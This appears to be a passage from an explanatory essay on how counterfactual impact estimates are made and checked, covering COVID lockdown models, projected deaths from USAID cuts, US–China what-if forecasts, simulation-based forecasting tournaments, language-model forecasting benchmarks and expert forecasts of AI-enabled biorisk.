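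They suspected that the model attributed most of the fall in R to whichever measure came last, so they changed the order of Sweden's measures in three runs using the same deaths. Sweden had banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the ban on public events. It had also moved older students online while keeping younger children in school, which could be counted as closing schools or not. With the later ban, the model attributed most of the fall to the ban. With the earlier one, it attributed most of the fall to school closure, or to the advice on social distancing if schools were counted as not having closed.

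Soltesz and colleagues accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus. But they concluded that nobody could reliably measure the effect of each one, because most countries had introduced them within a few weeks of each other.

In a reply published alongside, five of the original authors and a new colleague conceded that the model needed a large special adjustment to explain Sweden, and that Sweden had relied on voluntary distancing. They still defended lockdown as the most effective single measure. They put the probability of this at 76 percent in the version their critics preferred, 96 percent when they analyzed each country separately and combined the results, and 100 percent in two versions that allowed effects to vary between countries. Reporting all four versions is a useful way to show structural uncertainty, because a reader who saw only the last figure would think the question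 was settled.

They also tested the method on simulated epidemics where they knew the true effects. They gave one measure a large effect and the others small ones, and added a hidden influence, such as spontaneous caution, that the fitted model did not include. The model still recovered the right effects. But the hidden influence began at a random time, so the test did not cover the hardest case, which arose in March 2020 when people became frightened in the same weeks that governments issued their orders.

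Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, compared the European model with a second one that the Imperial group had built for American states. In the second model, R depends on how much people move around, measured from phone data, instead of changing when a government acts. Applied to Europe, it showed transmission already falling before the lockdowns began, which left them with little or no benefit. Two models from the same group therefore produced nearly opposite estimates of lockdown's effect. The second model's result doesn't settle the disagreement, since people may have stayed home early because they expected an order, and phone data don't record their reasons.

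### Legal orders and voluntary caution

The best evidence on why people stayed home came from comparing places with and without stay-at-home orders. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compared visits to similar American businesses in the same commuting zone, some under a local order and others not. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits began falling before the orders started, and fell more steeply in counties with more COVID deaths. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

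Although lockdowns account for only 12 percent of the change in behavior, they can account for a much larger share of the change in infections, because infections multiply. As a rough illustration, suppose the American proportions also held for the fall in Europe's R from 3.8 to 0.66. Voluntary caution alone would then have brought R down to about 1.03. The table follows 100 infected people and those they infect through seven rounds of transmission, which take about six weeks.

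| What changes | R | Further infections |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary caution and legal orders | 0.66 | about 180 |
| Voluntary caution only | 1.03 | about 790 |
| Nothing | 3.8 | about 1.55 million, before immunity slows the spread |

The orders prevent about 600 infections, or three-quarters of the total, if people would have been cautious without them. Caution and orders together prevent more than a million infections compared with a public that never reacts. The epidemic is the same in both comparisons, and most of lockdown's apparent success in the second comes from the choice of baseline.

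Shop visits in America are a poor guide to infections in Italy, where the lockdown was stricter. Some of the caution that Goolsbee and Syverson call voluntary may have been a response to official warnings, or to an order in the next county. Still, *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to American data and reached a similar conclusion. The methods without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effect of government measures, because people changed their behavior at the same time.

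Sweden, which didn't lock down, is a rough check on the size of the effect. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 3.7 percent of Swedes had caught the virus by 4 May, compared with 1.0 percent of Danes and 0.46 percent of Norwegians. Sweden's infection rate was far below the rate in the rerun but several times higher than its neighbors'. Sweden had banned large gatherings, so its rate doesn't show what would have happened with no measures at all. The virus may also have been more widespread there before its neighbors locked down.

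Each of the two baselines needs its own sentence, as in this example, where the range in the second sentence is invented: "Compared with a Europe in which neither governments nor the public reacted, about 3.1 million fewer people died by 4 May. Compared with one in which governments gave advice but no orders, the orders may have saved between 100,000 and a million lives, but we have low confidence in this range because we can't separate the effect of orders from the effect of fear." A minister deciding whether to impose another lockdown would need the second sentence much more than the first, because a public that had lived through one wave would not ignore the next.

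### Fourteen million deaths by 2030

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was the world's largest funder of humanitarian and development aid. In January 2025 the Trump administration suspended most foreign aid, and in March it announced it would cancel 83 percent of USAID's programs. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales et al., 2025), published in The Lancet that summer, estimated that the cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (interval 8.5 to 19.7 million), including those of about 4.5 million children under five.

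The researchers first compared death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 with the amount of USAID money each country received per person, sorted into four bands. They compared each country mainly with itself over time and adjusted for income, schooling, sanitation and several other factors. Death rates were 15 percent lower in the highest band than in the lowest. From this they calculated that USAID had prevented about 92 million deaths over the 21 years.

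They used the same relationship to project future deaths. A country with 100,000 deaths a year that falls from the highest band to the lowest would have about 117,600 (100,000 / 0.85). They simulated all 133 countries up to 2030 under two scenarios, one with funding at its 2023 level and one with an 83 percent cut in 2025 and no USAID funding from 2026 on. They ran each scenario a thousand times, varying the estimated effects within their statistical error, and took the interval from the spread of results.

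Like the interval for the lockdown estimate, this one is conditional on the scenario. Cavalcanti and colleagues call theirs a "worst-case scenario" late in the paper, but in the abstract they attribute the 14 million deaths to "the current steep funding cuts". News coverage such as Michigan Public's *Study* (2025) gave the condition as "if the current cuts continue through 2030", and UCLA, where one of the authors works, said in a press release that "recent" cuts could lead to the deaths.

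The difference can be estimated from the study's yearly figures. In its projections, the 83 percent cut causes about 1.8 million deaths in 2025, and complete termination causes about 2.5 million in 2026. If the 2025 toll repeated every year through 2030, the total would be about 10.7 million, so more than 3 million of the 14 million deaths depend on cuts that had not yet happened. Even the size of the 2025 cut is uncertain, because 83 percent is the share of programs canceled, which may differ from the share of money removed.

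In a later study of cuts by all donors, the projected number of deaths depends heavily on the assumed size of the cut. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports the study's two scenarios, and *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* describes the milder one as an 11 percent reduction each year.

| Who cuts, and by how much | Additional deaths by 2030 |
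|---|---|
| United States: 83% in 2025, everything from 2026 | 14.1 million |
| United States: the 2025 toll repeated every year | 10.7 million |
| All donors: 11% a year | 9.4 million |
| All donors: severe cuts | 22.6 million |

The all-donor study covers fewer countries, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, a reader who knew only the headlines would be surprised that the estimated death toll is lower for aid cuts by all donors than for US cuts alone.

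Just as the lockdown estimate assumed that the public would not react, the aid projection leaves out how others would respond to the cuts. Only USAID funding differs between its two scenarios, so no government raises its health budget and no charity takes over a clinic that loses funding. Some would surely try, but they were unlikely to replace most of the money because other donors were also cutting aid, including by 40 percent in Britain and 37 percent in France.

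### Did aid have such a large effect?

All of these figures depend on whether USAID reduced death rates by as much as the study estimates. Reason's *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?* argues that this is impossible. If the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, about 79 million more people would have died by 2021, so USAID would have to account for more than the entire improvement.

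This argument compares figures with different baselines. The 79 million is relative to a world where death rates had stayed at their 2001 levels, while the 92 million is relative to a world without USAID. Annual AIDS deaths were rising in 2001, so death rates in Africa might well have risen without treatment. Aid that prevented such a rise would have saved lives even if death rates never fell.

A better argument in Reason is that countries receiving a lot of American aid often receive a lot from other donors too, and the study did not adjust for that other aid. USAID provides about 60 percent of American aid, and the United States provides about a third of all government aid, so USAID's share is about a fifth. If other donors' money works equally well, all government aid would have prevented about 460 million deaths in two decades. It seems more likely that other donors' aid prevented some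 of the 92 million deaths attributed to USAID. Those deaths would not follow from a withdrawal by the United States alone.

The total also looks too high when compared with deaths worldwide. The study gives 92 million as 7.0 percent of all deaths, which implies about 62 million deaths a year in the 133 countries. The whole world had 52 million deaths in 2001, according to UN figures in the Reason article, and averaged well below 62 million a year over the period. There seems to be an error in how the study converted death rates into numbers of deaths, and the same conversion may have inflated the forecast.

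The critics also object to the study's controls for piped water and education, which USAID helped pay for. Controlling for them would usually make the estimated benefit of aid too small, though in some circumstances it can make aid appear to have a benefit it doesn't have.

*I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much the statistical choices matter. Cavalcanti and colleagues had not published their code, so the post's author gathered similar data for 129 countries and left out all control variables. Using the study's type of model and bands, he found that death rates were about 14 percent lower in the countries with the most aid, close to the published 15 percent. When he recalculated the bands for each year, the reduction shrank to about 6 percent. With another common type of model, it was about 5 percent. Neither of the smaller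 reductions was statistically significant.

The post treats this as a sign that the researchers chose the version that gave the strongest result. A commenter objected that dropping the controls makes any real effect harder to detect, so we should expect mixed results. Cavalcanti and colleagues had also tried the other type of model, with their controls, and reported that the findings held. They also found no link between aid and deaths from injuries. This is reassuring because aid is unlikely to prevent car crashes, so a link would suggest that something else was improving in those countries.

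The accusation of cherry-picking is unproven, but it is still worth reporting how much the forecast depends on the estimated effect. If the true effect were 5 percent instead of 15, and the deaths shrank in proportion, the forecast would be around 5 million, well below the bottom of the published interval. That would still be an enormous loss, and an official who opposed the cuts because they would kill 14 million people should probably still oppose them if they would kill 5 million.

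Estimates by other methods differ by similar amounts, but none is small. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite an estimate that USAID prevented about 3.3 million deaths a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.6 million, and an online tracker's projection that ending USAID's funding would cause almost 1 million a year. Their own figure is about 2.4 million.

### Checking the forecast in late 2026

Two of the six forecast years are now over or nearly over, and the assumed cut is the easiest thing to check. The scenario assumed that American funding would fall to zero in 2026. It didn't, because although USAID closed as an independent agency in July 2025, the State Department took over the surviving programs. If fewer than 2.5 million additional people turn out to have died this year, that won't refute the forecast, which was conditional on a cut that didn't fully happen.

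Counting the deaths is much harder. Many of the poorest countries register only a fraction of them, and the study, published in 2025, could use death rates only up to 2021. The forecast toll for 2025 is roughly 3 percent of all deaths in the world, a change small enough that a war, a bad malaria season or a revised population estimate could hide it. Even with an accurate count, we would still have to know how many people would have died with the aid in place. Economists faced the same problem of an unobserved baseline with the 2009 stimulus, but they had better data.

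Child deaths are a better test because the predicted change is larger. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, so the 690,000 additional deaths forecast for 2025 would be an increase of about 14 percent. Surveys that ask mothers about their children could detect that, though usually some years later. But USAID had been the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, a major source of such data, and the cuts ended that funding too.

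Running totals of deaths from the cuts are estimates, not counts of recorded deaths. The online tracker estimated about 193,000 deaths by mid-April 2025, less than three months after the suspension, by combining the lost funding with assumptions about how many lives that funding saves. If those assumptions are too high, the total will be too high, and it will keep rising regardless of how many people actually die.

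Clinic records are more informative. Researchers can use them to count the patients who stopped collecting HIV drugs after a program closed, and to compare districts that lost a program with similar districts that kept one. By late 2026, such studies can establish that particular closures caused deaths and estimate how many. Researchers can't extrapolate from these studies to a worldwide total, because programs with good records are rarely typical of the rest. They also can't use the studies to predict what donors and governments will do before 2030.

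## Testing what-if judgments in US–China history and simulated worlds

Nobody can rerun 2025 with USAID's budget restored and count who survives, so researchers have had to test indirectly how well people make such what-if judgments. They have worked out how a different past would change experts' forecasts, checked whether experts' answers are consistent with each other, and scored people and computer programs on simulated worlds, where an experimenter can run the same history twice.

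### Would a better-prepared Taiwan have changed the forecast?

By 2021 most American analysts agreed that relations with China had gone badly wrong, and many blamed particular American decisions. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, ran a pilot study of how much four of those decisions mattered. (Tetlock is the psychologist who had asked experts about a Soviet Union without Reagan.)

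The researchers interviewed 15 specialists on US–China relations and read the work of many more. They sorted the opinions into four schools of thought, according to how aggressive the specialists thought China's intentions were and how strong they thought its capabilities were. They described each school in an 800-word essay, cut the essay to 80 words, and then estimated what probabilities the school's members would give. They estimated that the most hawkish school, which thinks China is both aggressive and strong, would give an 80 percent probability that China was "more aggressive", and that the least worried school would give 30 percent.

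They did the same for five possible futures. China might lash out militarily within ten years, gain a large technological lead, match American military strength, run into unexpected economic trouble, or cooperate with the United States to the benefit of both. Four schools and five futures make 20 probabilities. The researchers then changed the past in four ways and estimated all 20 again for each, which made 80 revised probabilities. In the altered pasts the United States

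- pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defenses,
- took a harder line when China and the Philippines clashed over the Scarborough Shoal,
- stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it left in 2017, or
- never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

Changing past events shifted the probability estimates very little. Supposing that Taiwan had prepared more lowered the hawkish school's probability that China would lash out from 39 to 32 percent. Removing the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, a far larger change to history, lowered the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan by only 3 points. No future's probability fell from well above 50 percent to well below it.

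Scoblic and colleagues call their method a "silver" standard. The gold standard would be the alternative history itself. They instead estimated how much a different past would change analysts' view of the present, so the 7 points are a difference in what hawks would believe, which may not be the difference in the risk of war. The researchers estimated the hawks' numbers from interviews and published writing rather than asking for them, and admit that they may have misread some. As an example, they cite the China specialist Oriana Skylar Mastro, who wrote that it was time to take seriously the possibility that China "could soon use force", a sentence in which Sherman Kent would have found no odds.

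### How the pilot turned a changed past into a changed forecast

The researchers calculated the revised forecasts with a Bayesian net, a diagram of linked beliefs with probabilities on the links, so that changing one belief changes the others consistently. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose hawks think that an aggressive China has a 45 percent chance of lashing out and an unaggressive one 15 percent. If they are 80 percent sure that China is aggressive, the overall chance is

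(0.80 × 45%) + (0.20 × 15%) = 39%

Analysts would lower this to 32 percent only if news about the past cut their belief that China is aggressive from 80 to about 57 percent. So a large shift in what they think of China changes their predictions only modestly. Scoblic and colleagues say this often surprises people who haven't done the arithmetic.

The pilot may have left out deterrence. As described, the altered past affects the forecast only by changing how analysts see China's intentions and capabilities. But the usual reason for arming Taiwan is to deter China even if its intentions and capabilities stay the same. In the example, deterrence would lower the 45 percent. If better defenses cut it to 30, the overall chance would fall to 27 percent, even though the hawks still thought China just as aggressive. The hawks who wanted Taiwan to spend more presumably had deterrence in mind, so the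 finding that their preferred past "does little" for their forecast may come from the structure of the diagram.

A 7-point fall is also large when the event is a war. A president who could lower the chance of Chinese military action from 39 to 32 percent would remove nearly a fifth of the risk. The article calls the fall "merely" 7 points and stresses that likely events stayed likely, but an event can become much less probable without crossing 50 percent, and this one started below it.

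The researchers add that the changes were almost always within the original forecasts' margin of error. This is limited support for calling the changes unimportant, because the same mistake can affect both estimates. If the 39 percent is too high because the researchers overestimated how worried hawks are, the 32 percent is probably too high as well, and the difference between them could still be about right. The pilot had no way to measure the uncertainty in that difference.

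Scoblic and colleagues list five possible explanations of their result, including that the method is worthless, that they put the wrong numbers on people's opinions, and that they picked the wrong turning points. They left out, for example, China's entry to the World Trade Organization and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They answer that they used the events their experts raised, and that it would be odd for people to argue about events that obviously didn't matter. This is a good answer to the experts, but it doesn't show that the omitted events didn't matter either.

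Another possibility is that the model is right and the experts would reject it anyway. The article supports this with almost seventy years of research, beginning with the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple statistical models beat expert judgment. Researchers could tell that those models were better because they could compare both with what happened. Here there is no known outcome to compare with, and all we know about the model is that it is more consistent than a person.

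The last explanation is that the result is roughly true and the famous turning points weren't turning points. A cautious version of the finding might read: "We estimate that the analysts most worried about China would now put the chance of Chinese military action by 2031 at about 32 percent instead of 39 if the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare. We inferred these figures from their writing and have low confidence in the difference, which leaves out any direct effect of Taiwan's defenses on China's decision." The researchers could then ask the analysts whether they agree with this statement. When the ten years are up in 2031, the researchers can also partly check the 39 percent against what happened, but they can't check the 32 percent because it depends on something the United States didn't do.

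### What experts do when someone asks them

Many experts thought the turning points mattered. If they were wrong, the reason may be that people prefer what-ifs that vindicate positions they have already taken in public, as Scoblic and colleagues suggest. The political scientist Levy (2015) calls these "counterfactuals of convenience" in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*.

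Tetlock found evidence of this in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), which reports two studies of people who follow world politics professionally. In one, he compared their general theories with their views on whether history had nearly gone another way. The experts tended to reject claims of near misses that would count against the theory they favored. For example, someone who thinks nuclear deterrence is very reliable has a reason to doubt that the Cold War ever came close to a nuclear exchange.

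The other study concerned predictions that had failed, and in it the experts were much more willing to argue that events had nearly gone another way. An expert who had expected hard-liners to retake control in Moscow could cite the coup of August 1991, which collapsed after three days, and say he had almost been right. Both habits were strongest in experts who liked simple explanations and definite answers.

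Rejecting a near miss can be reasonable. Good evidence that deterrence works is also evidence that the Cuban missile crisis was less dangerous than it looked. Tetlock acknowledged that people could judge the experts' reluctance very differently. Experts are harder to defend when they apply a strict standard to near misses that hurt a theory and a lenient one to those that excuse a failed prediction.

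An obvious remedy is to make experts imagine the alternatives in detail. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tried this in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked specialists how likely a more violent ending had been at different points in the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully in October 1962. Some considered the violent endings as a single group. Others "unpacked" them, considering separately whether the fighting would have stayed in the Caribbean, how many people would have died, and whether anyone would have used nuclear weapons.

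Unpacking made the violent endings seem more likely, even though it added no information about the crisis. The following example uses invented numbers to show the kind of answer unpacking can produce.

| Ending of the crisis | Judged as a whole | Judged in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 70% | 70% |
| Conventional fighting around Cuba only | | 20% |
| Conventional fighting that spreads | | 15% |
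| Nuclear weapons used | | 10% |
| All violent endings | 30% | 45% |
| Total | 100% | 115% |

The right-hand column can't be correct, because exactly one ending had to happen. When people think about each violent ending separately, it becomes vivid, and they raise its probability without lowering the others enough. Tetlock and Lebow found that the more open-minded experts, who were more willing to admit that history could have gone differently, were also more prone to this error.

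An analyst can catch this mistake without knowing what would have happened, by listing every ending and making the probabilities add up to 100 percent. The Bayesian net in the US–China pilot does this kind of calculation automatically. Neither method can determine whether the violent endings should total 30 percent or 45 percent.

### Scoring people on replayed simulations

Finding out who is right, and not just who is consistent, requires running events both with and without the change. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which had sponsored the tournament of 888,328 forecasts, paid several research teams to try this. Its program description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, noted that little research had examined whether counterfactual forecasts were accurate, or whether organizations that hold postmortems usually learn the right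 lessons from them.

The organizers of FOCUS changed one thing in a simulation, reran it and compared the result with people's forecasts. Tetlock's group was one of the teams. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, interviewed Tetlock while he was using the strategy game Civilization V for this purpose and invited listeners to sign up for the tournament. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, some of the best forecasters from the earlier tournament joined him.

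Widmer, Summerville and colleagues report the most specific results in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. They put people into groups of three and trained them for an hour on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego, the card game Hanabi and a model of city traffic. The participants then practised a method of analysis for three hours and worked for 12 hours over six days. Each group answered 18 questions, six for each of three changes to the simulated history.

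They began with background material on what usually happens in such games. Each member then drew up a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast by assigning probabilities to a set of possible outcomes. After discussing their disagreements, the members revised their forecasts.

The researchers then had several judgments from each person, and they compared ways of combining them into one group answer. The table shows how much each method changed the error compared with a plain average of the members' forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

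| Method of combining | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Include each person's earlier judgments | −0.0066 |
| Favor people who followed the process closely | −0.0052 |
| Favor people who scored well on tests of numeracy and reflection | −0.0023 |
| Favor people who were confident in themselves | −0.0009 |
| Favor people who were accurate about the factual outcome | +0.0019 |
| Favor people in whom teammates had confidence | +0.0034 |

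Including the earlier judgments helped most, although people had made them before hearing their teammates' arguments. Psychologists call the benefit of averaging one person's answers the "crowd within". A person who answers the same question twice makes different errors each time, and averaging cancels some of them. If the true chance is 50 percent and someone says 70 and then 40, the average of 55 is closer than either. Averaging helps less when both answers err in the same direction. Widmer and colleagues point out that participants did most of their causal analysis before making the earlier judgments, so these weren't wild guesses.

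All these differences are tiny. If the scores were on the same scale as Brier scores, where always answering 50 percent earns 0.25, the largest improvement would be under 3 percent of that score. The listed results also don't include significance tests, so the order of the rows may be partly due to chance. Still, averaging a first and a final judgment takes almost no extra effort, and an intelligence office could start doing it right away.

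Giving more weight to people who were accurate about things that really happened didn't help at all here, which is a small warning to anyone who hopes to choose good judges of counterfactuals by their factual record. Favoring people who were confident in themselves reduced the error very slightly, while favoring those whom teammates trusted most increased it.

*Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes another FOCUS team's five-stage process, which made analysts work out several possible paths before settling on a forecast. The team made a separate version for each of five sets of challenges and presents this as a sign of the framework's flexibility, but it could equally suggest that a method suited to one simulated world has to be rebuilt for the next.

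IARPA now says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn lessons from the past and helped them "correctly answer" how history would have differed if someone had acted otherwise. These claims are also impact estimates, but the agency doesn't say in its summary how much the analysts improved or what they were compared with.

### A saved game with one change

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. It uses Freeciv, a free game modeled on Civilization in which several societies found cities, invent things and fight each other. The computer plays all sides. At turn 60 the benchmark produces a report on the state of the world. The example printed in the paper has about 300 lines of text, plus maps. A language model reads the report and forecasts the state of the game at turns 90, 120 and so on up to 270. For example, it might forecast whether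 a civilization called Komi, which has 19 cities at turn 60, will have more than 25 at turn 240. The game then continues, and the benchmark scores the forecasts.

For a what-if question, the program copies the saved game, changes one thing, and continues the altered copy. Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The model forecasts the outcome first without information about the change and then with it, and the benchmark scores both forecasts against what happens in the altered game. If Komi ends up with more than 25 cities in the altered game, raising the forecast from 40 to 70 percent improves the model's Brier score from 0.36 to 0.09.

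This tests P(O | do(A)), the probability of an outcome when someone intervenes to take an action, because the experimenters made the change themselves. In an ordinary game, a government may become a republic because it was already rich, which would distort the comparison in the same way that made sanctions seem to cause wars.

All nine language models in the main comparison forecast better on average when told about the change. Their Brier scores improved by an average of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The gold is an easy case. In the example report, the three richest civilizations hold between 261 and 455 gold at turn 60, so a model can improve its forecast of an early treasury just by adding 500. The effects of a republic are harder to work out, so it is more impressive that every model improved there.

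Lee and colleagues also tested whether the word "if" was enough to change the answers. As a placebo, they gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a conditional question in which nothing had really changed. Its score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 without the condition. With the real change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360.

The researchers take this as a sign that the model responds to the content of the change rather than its phrasing. That seems right, but the model still forecast badly, since its score of 0.360 is worse than it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Opus 4.5 wasn't one of the nine models with reported gains, so the two results don't contradict each other. It may have drawn the wrong conclusions from the change, or the altered game may have been harder to predict. Scoring its original forecasts against the altered game as well would separate the two explanations.

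The models were not very good at the unaltered games either. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for the best of the nine to 0.313 for the worst. The average across all nine was 0.205 at turn 90 but 0.287 at turn 210. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, which beats the models on the more distant questions. They had no trouble reading the reports, since they almost always answered questions about turn 60 itself correctly. On some questions they had to give a treasury figure with only a 10 percent chance of the real value falling below it. By the last turns the real value fell below it about half the time, so they badly underestimated how often a civilization would be ruined. All these models have since been superseded, and newer ones may do better.

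Ten people tried 24 questions about two unaltered games. Their combined forecast had an average error of 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 from dividing the probability equally among all the answers. Combining the forecasts helped, since the average individual error was 0.171. But the sample is very small, and nobody tested these people on altered games.

An improved score on the altered game doesn't show that the model got the size of the impact right, because the impact depends on both branches. Chance also affects how each game continues, so Lee and colleagues propose running the same starting point many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. This could make the benchmark more useful for impact estimates than it has been so far. Suppose Komi passes 25 cities in 62 of 100 ordinary continuations and in 71 of 100 altered ones. The impact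 of the change is then about 9 percentage points, and both terms of the formula are known apart from sampling error. A forecaster who said 50 and 85 percent would get the direction right but overestimate the impact by 26 points.

Lee and colleagues call their altered games demonstrations and say there are too few of them to test this ability properly. They also warn that skill in this game may not carry over to worlds with opponents who adapt, because the game's rules are fixed and its computer players follow scripts.

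### Language models and real policies

Some real-world what-if questions have answers, at least on average, because researchers have run trials or found good comparison groups. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on 40 such findings from economics and social science. In some cases the models had to answer yes or no, and in others say whether a policy raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. With five wordings of each request and ten repetitions of each wording, there were 8,000 trials in total.

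The models were right 79.6 percent of the time overall. They got 98.7 percent of the yes-or-no cases right and 69.3 percent of the three-way ones, where guessing would get about 33 percent. Accuracy by model ranged from 67.6 percent for GPT-4.1 to 96.3 percent for GPT-5.2.

He was mainly interested in findings that contradict common sense. In one study, more parents collected their children late after daycare centers began fining them for it, apparently because the fine made lateness feel like a service they had paid for. Although this result is famous, the models got it right only 39 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the three-way cases with unsurprising answers, but by only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones.

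He concludes that how intuitive a finding is matters most. The evidence for this is mixed, because the models' overall accuracy on three-way questions was almost the same for the obvious cases (68.2 percent) as for the counter-intuitive ones (69 percent). Some cases were much harder than others, but the intuitiveness labels don't explain the differences very well, and the three people who checked the labels agreed only moderately. Some of the official answers are also disputed, including the hardest case, a finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime.

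The models were easily swayed, which should worry a ministry most. When the request falsely said that analysts agreed the policy had had no effect, accuracy on the three-way cases fell to 34.2 percent, barely better than guessing. If an official tells a language model what the office thinks before asking for an independent view, the model may just repeat the office's opinion.

Asking the same model ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent. The models tended to repeat the same mistake, so there were few differing errors for averaging to cancel out. This is a reason to be careful about treating repeated answers from one model as independent judgments.

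He chose findings so well known that they were probably in the models' training data, so the test can't separate memory from judgment. It also covers only the direction of each effect. Correctly answering that a policy raised employment doesn't show that a model can distinguish a rise of 1 percentage point from a rise of 10, or that it can attach the right level of confidence to its answer.

### From games to politics

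Some indirect evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over from one task to another, so someone who judges altered games well may also judge altered politics well. In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and students on laboratory tests of consistent and coherent reasoning. Lee and colleagues ranked 30 language models on the unaltered game and on a benchmark of real-world questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.63 for questions about turn 90 but only 0.17 for turn 210.

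So models that forecast better in the game also tend to forecast better outside it, with plenty of exceptions. This is little evidence about counterfactual judgment, because neither ranking involved counterfactuals. The correlation also partly reflects the mix of strong and weak models, since strong models are better at most things. It would be less useful for comparing ten experienced analysts who are all fairly capable.

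Much of the trouble in Tetlock's studies seems to have arisen when a what-if threatened a theory that the experts had defended for years. Games also leave this out, because players haven't spent years defending a theory about whether Komi should become a republic. A high score in a game shows that someone can reason about cause and effect when they have nothing at stake, but it is weak evidence of how they will judge the invasion of Iraq, especially if they supported it.

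Predicting the results of real experiments is a closer test of what-if judgment. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academic experts how different payments and encouragements would change the effort people put into a simple typing task. The average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts, while academic rank and citations didn't predict who would be accurate. The experts were forecasting effects on real people, and their forecasts could be checked against a comparison group. Typing for small payments is very different from a crisis over Taiwan, which offers no comparison group, but ministries could ask their analysts to predict the results of policy trials before they come out.

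A record on real political events has weaknesses of its own. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. The researchers also found that, with the same forecasts, the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

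## Forecasts of biological risk with and without AI safeguards

Several AI companies restrict what their language models will tell users about dangerous viruses. The value of these restrictions depends on how much more likely a human-caused epidemic would be without them. Nobody has shown that a language model helped start an epidemic, so there are no confirmed cases to count, and the available estimates come mostly from asking people.

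The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the best-known attempt to forecast these risks, a 2025 study with 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. One assumption was that by early 2026 a language model would match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Another was that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The table gives the experts' median answers.

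| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | +1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | +0.95 points |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | +0.1 points |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. Together they lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the increase from the AI capability. For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, that is an average of 850 lives saved a year. The figure assumes that governments pass the law, so it doesn't show what AI companies could achieve alone.

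The table shows a larger increase in risk from a high score on a test than from half of all non-experts being able to make influenza, although the second seems far more dangerous. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it's a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

Forecasters who gave 0.3 percent were already allowing for some chance that AI would reach the stated level, so the first row also isn't quite a baseline for the second. Suppose an expert gave both medians and thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI would reach that level. Her estimate for a world where AI falls short would be about 0.17 percent, since (0.10 × 1.5) + (0.90 × 0.17) is about 0.3. On her view, the capability multiplies the risk by about nine, rather than by the five you get from dividing the second row by the first.

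The difference between two medians can also differ from the median change in individual experts' estimates. Suppose three experts raise their estimates from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and from 1 to 1.5 percent. The medians are 0.3 and 1.5 percent, as in the study, so they differ by 1.2 percentage points. But the individual increases are 0.1, 2.7 and 0.5 points, so the median increase is 0.5 points. A report on the impact of a capability should give both the median of the individual differences and the difference between the medians.

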